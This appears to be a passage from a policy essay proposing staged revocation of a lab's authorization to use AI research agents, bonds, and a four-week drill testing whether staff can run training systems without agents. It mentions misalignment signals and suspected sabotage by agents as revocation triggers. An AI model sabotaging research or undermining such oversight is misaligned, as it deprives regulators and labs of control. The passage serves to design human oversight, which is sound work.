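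A regulator could also withdraw authorization in stages. The lab might first lose the right to hand more work to agents, then a month later the right to let agents lead projects, and two months after that the right to use agents in research at all. People would take over gradually, and the regulator could act early because the first stage would do little damage. The withdrawal might stall there, so each later stage should begin automatically unless the lab has fixed the problem. The regulator should also be able to go straight to the last stage if it suspects sabotage.

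Officials will have less to argue about when something goes wrong if they have already agreed on what triggers each stage of a revocation. Most existing triggers concern the model, such as a dangerous ability or signs of misalignment. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Amodei's September essay adds capability checkpoints. An authorization could include a checkpoint that requires new permission before a model scoring above a set level does research, so that an old permission wouldn't cover much more capable agents.

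A lab can become more dependent on a model even if the model hasn't improved, because its researchers keep forgetting how to work without it. The authorization would need triggers for this growing dependence too, such as a failed drill or several failed audits in one quarter. Any trigger will sometimes cause a false alarm. It becomes a formality if the regulator sets the threshold too high to matter, or raises it whenever a lab gets close.

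A regulator could require the lab to post a **bond**, which it loses if it fails a drill. Suppose preparation costs $1 billion, and a prepared lab has a 10% chance of failing while an unprepared one has an 80% chance. Preparing then reduces the expected loss by 70% of the bond, so the bond must exceed about $1.43 billion to make preparation worthwhile. If tying up that money costs 5% a year, the lab pays about $70 million annually, which a company with more than $100 billion on hand can easily afford.

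American coal mining shows how a bond can fail. Since 1977, federal law has required coal companies to post a bond before mining to cover the cost of restoring the land, but it let states accept a financially strong company's own promise to pay instead. When three of the largest companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, they had roughly $2 billion in such promises outstanding. To avoid the same problem, an AI lab would have to deposit money with someone else.

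Rival labs should face the same standards and renewal dates. Otherwise a lab that spends money on preparation falls behind one that doesn't, and officials can use renewal to punish a company they dislike. The AI Futures Project points out that a limit on computing power applies to all frontier companies alike, whereas judging each company's risk leaves more room for abuse. Fixed drills and published pass marks also limit abuse to some extent. They would still cost a small lab proportionally more, because it needs people who can run its essential systems just as a large lab does. If the regulator exempts small labs for this reason, it should end each exemption before the lab reaches the frontier.

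### A four-week drill

Suppose a lab has 1,000 research staff and an authorization that expires on June 30. These numbers are invented, and a regulator would have to adjust them after the first few attempts.

In early February, outside evaluators give six teams, about 60 people, two days' notice that they will lose their AI agents. One team runs the main training system, and the evaluators pick the other five at random. For the first two weeks, the lab blocks the six teams from all AI assistance, including chatbots and AI search. For the last two weeks, it lets them use the fallback model. Safety monitors stay on throughout, and agents elsewhere in the lab may not do these teams' work. Six similar teams keep their agents for comparison.

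The teams continue their own projects and also do tasks that the evaluators set. The training team must stop a medium-sized run, restart it from a saved version and keep it healthy for three days. Each of the other teams must make a specified change to a system it owns. The evaluators also plant 20 faults in isolated copies of the code and experiment results. During the same quarter, auditors conduct 17 random comprehension audits across the lab.

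| Measure | Good result | Result that blocks renewal if a second drill confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the training run without AI | Within 3 working days | Not done in 10 working days |
| Changing their own systems without AI | 4 or 5 of the 5 teams succeed | 2 or fewer succeed |
| Planted faults found without AI | At least 14 of 20 | Fewer than 10 |
| Comprehension audits failed, across the lab | None or 1 of 17 | 3 or more |
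| Forbidden use of AI | None | Any that managers knew about |
| Output compared with teams that kept their agents | Recorded each week | None |

Results that fall between the two columns would lead to a shorter renewal, perhaps six months, with a list of repairs. The limit of three failed audits is a compromise. If a quarter of the lab's contributions would fail an audit, 17 independent audits would produce three or more failures about 84% of the time. If only 5% of contributions would fail, the chance of three or more failures is about 5%.

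A large fall in output should not block renewal, because that would punish the lab for having good agents. The weekly output figures are still useful for estimating recovery time. Output should rise when the fallback model arrives in the third week, though part of the rise will come from two weeks of practice.

If output falls by 68.5% during the drill, as in the loss model, the lab loses about 0.3% of a year's research. A lab that does badly has two months to fix the problems, which Bodkin and colleagues consider a reasonable period for relearning an important system. The evaluators repeat the drill with different tasks in May, which leaves the regulator a few weeks to decide before June 30.

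A second failure to restart the training run should count most heavily against renewal, because people who can't control a training run can't safely train anything once the agents are gone. Being slow without agents is less serious, since people can get faster. After a second failure, the regulator could refuse renewal only for agents that work on the training system and hold up new large runs until people can operate it, while the lab keeps its agents for everything else. Refusing renewal for all agents may seem perverse when the lab has just shown it can't manage without them, and the regulator would be tempted to renew for that reason.
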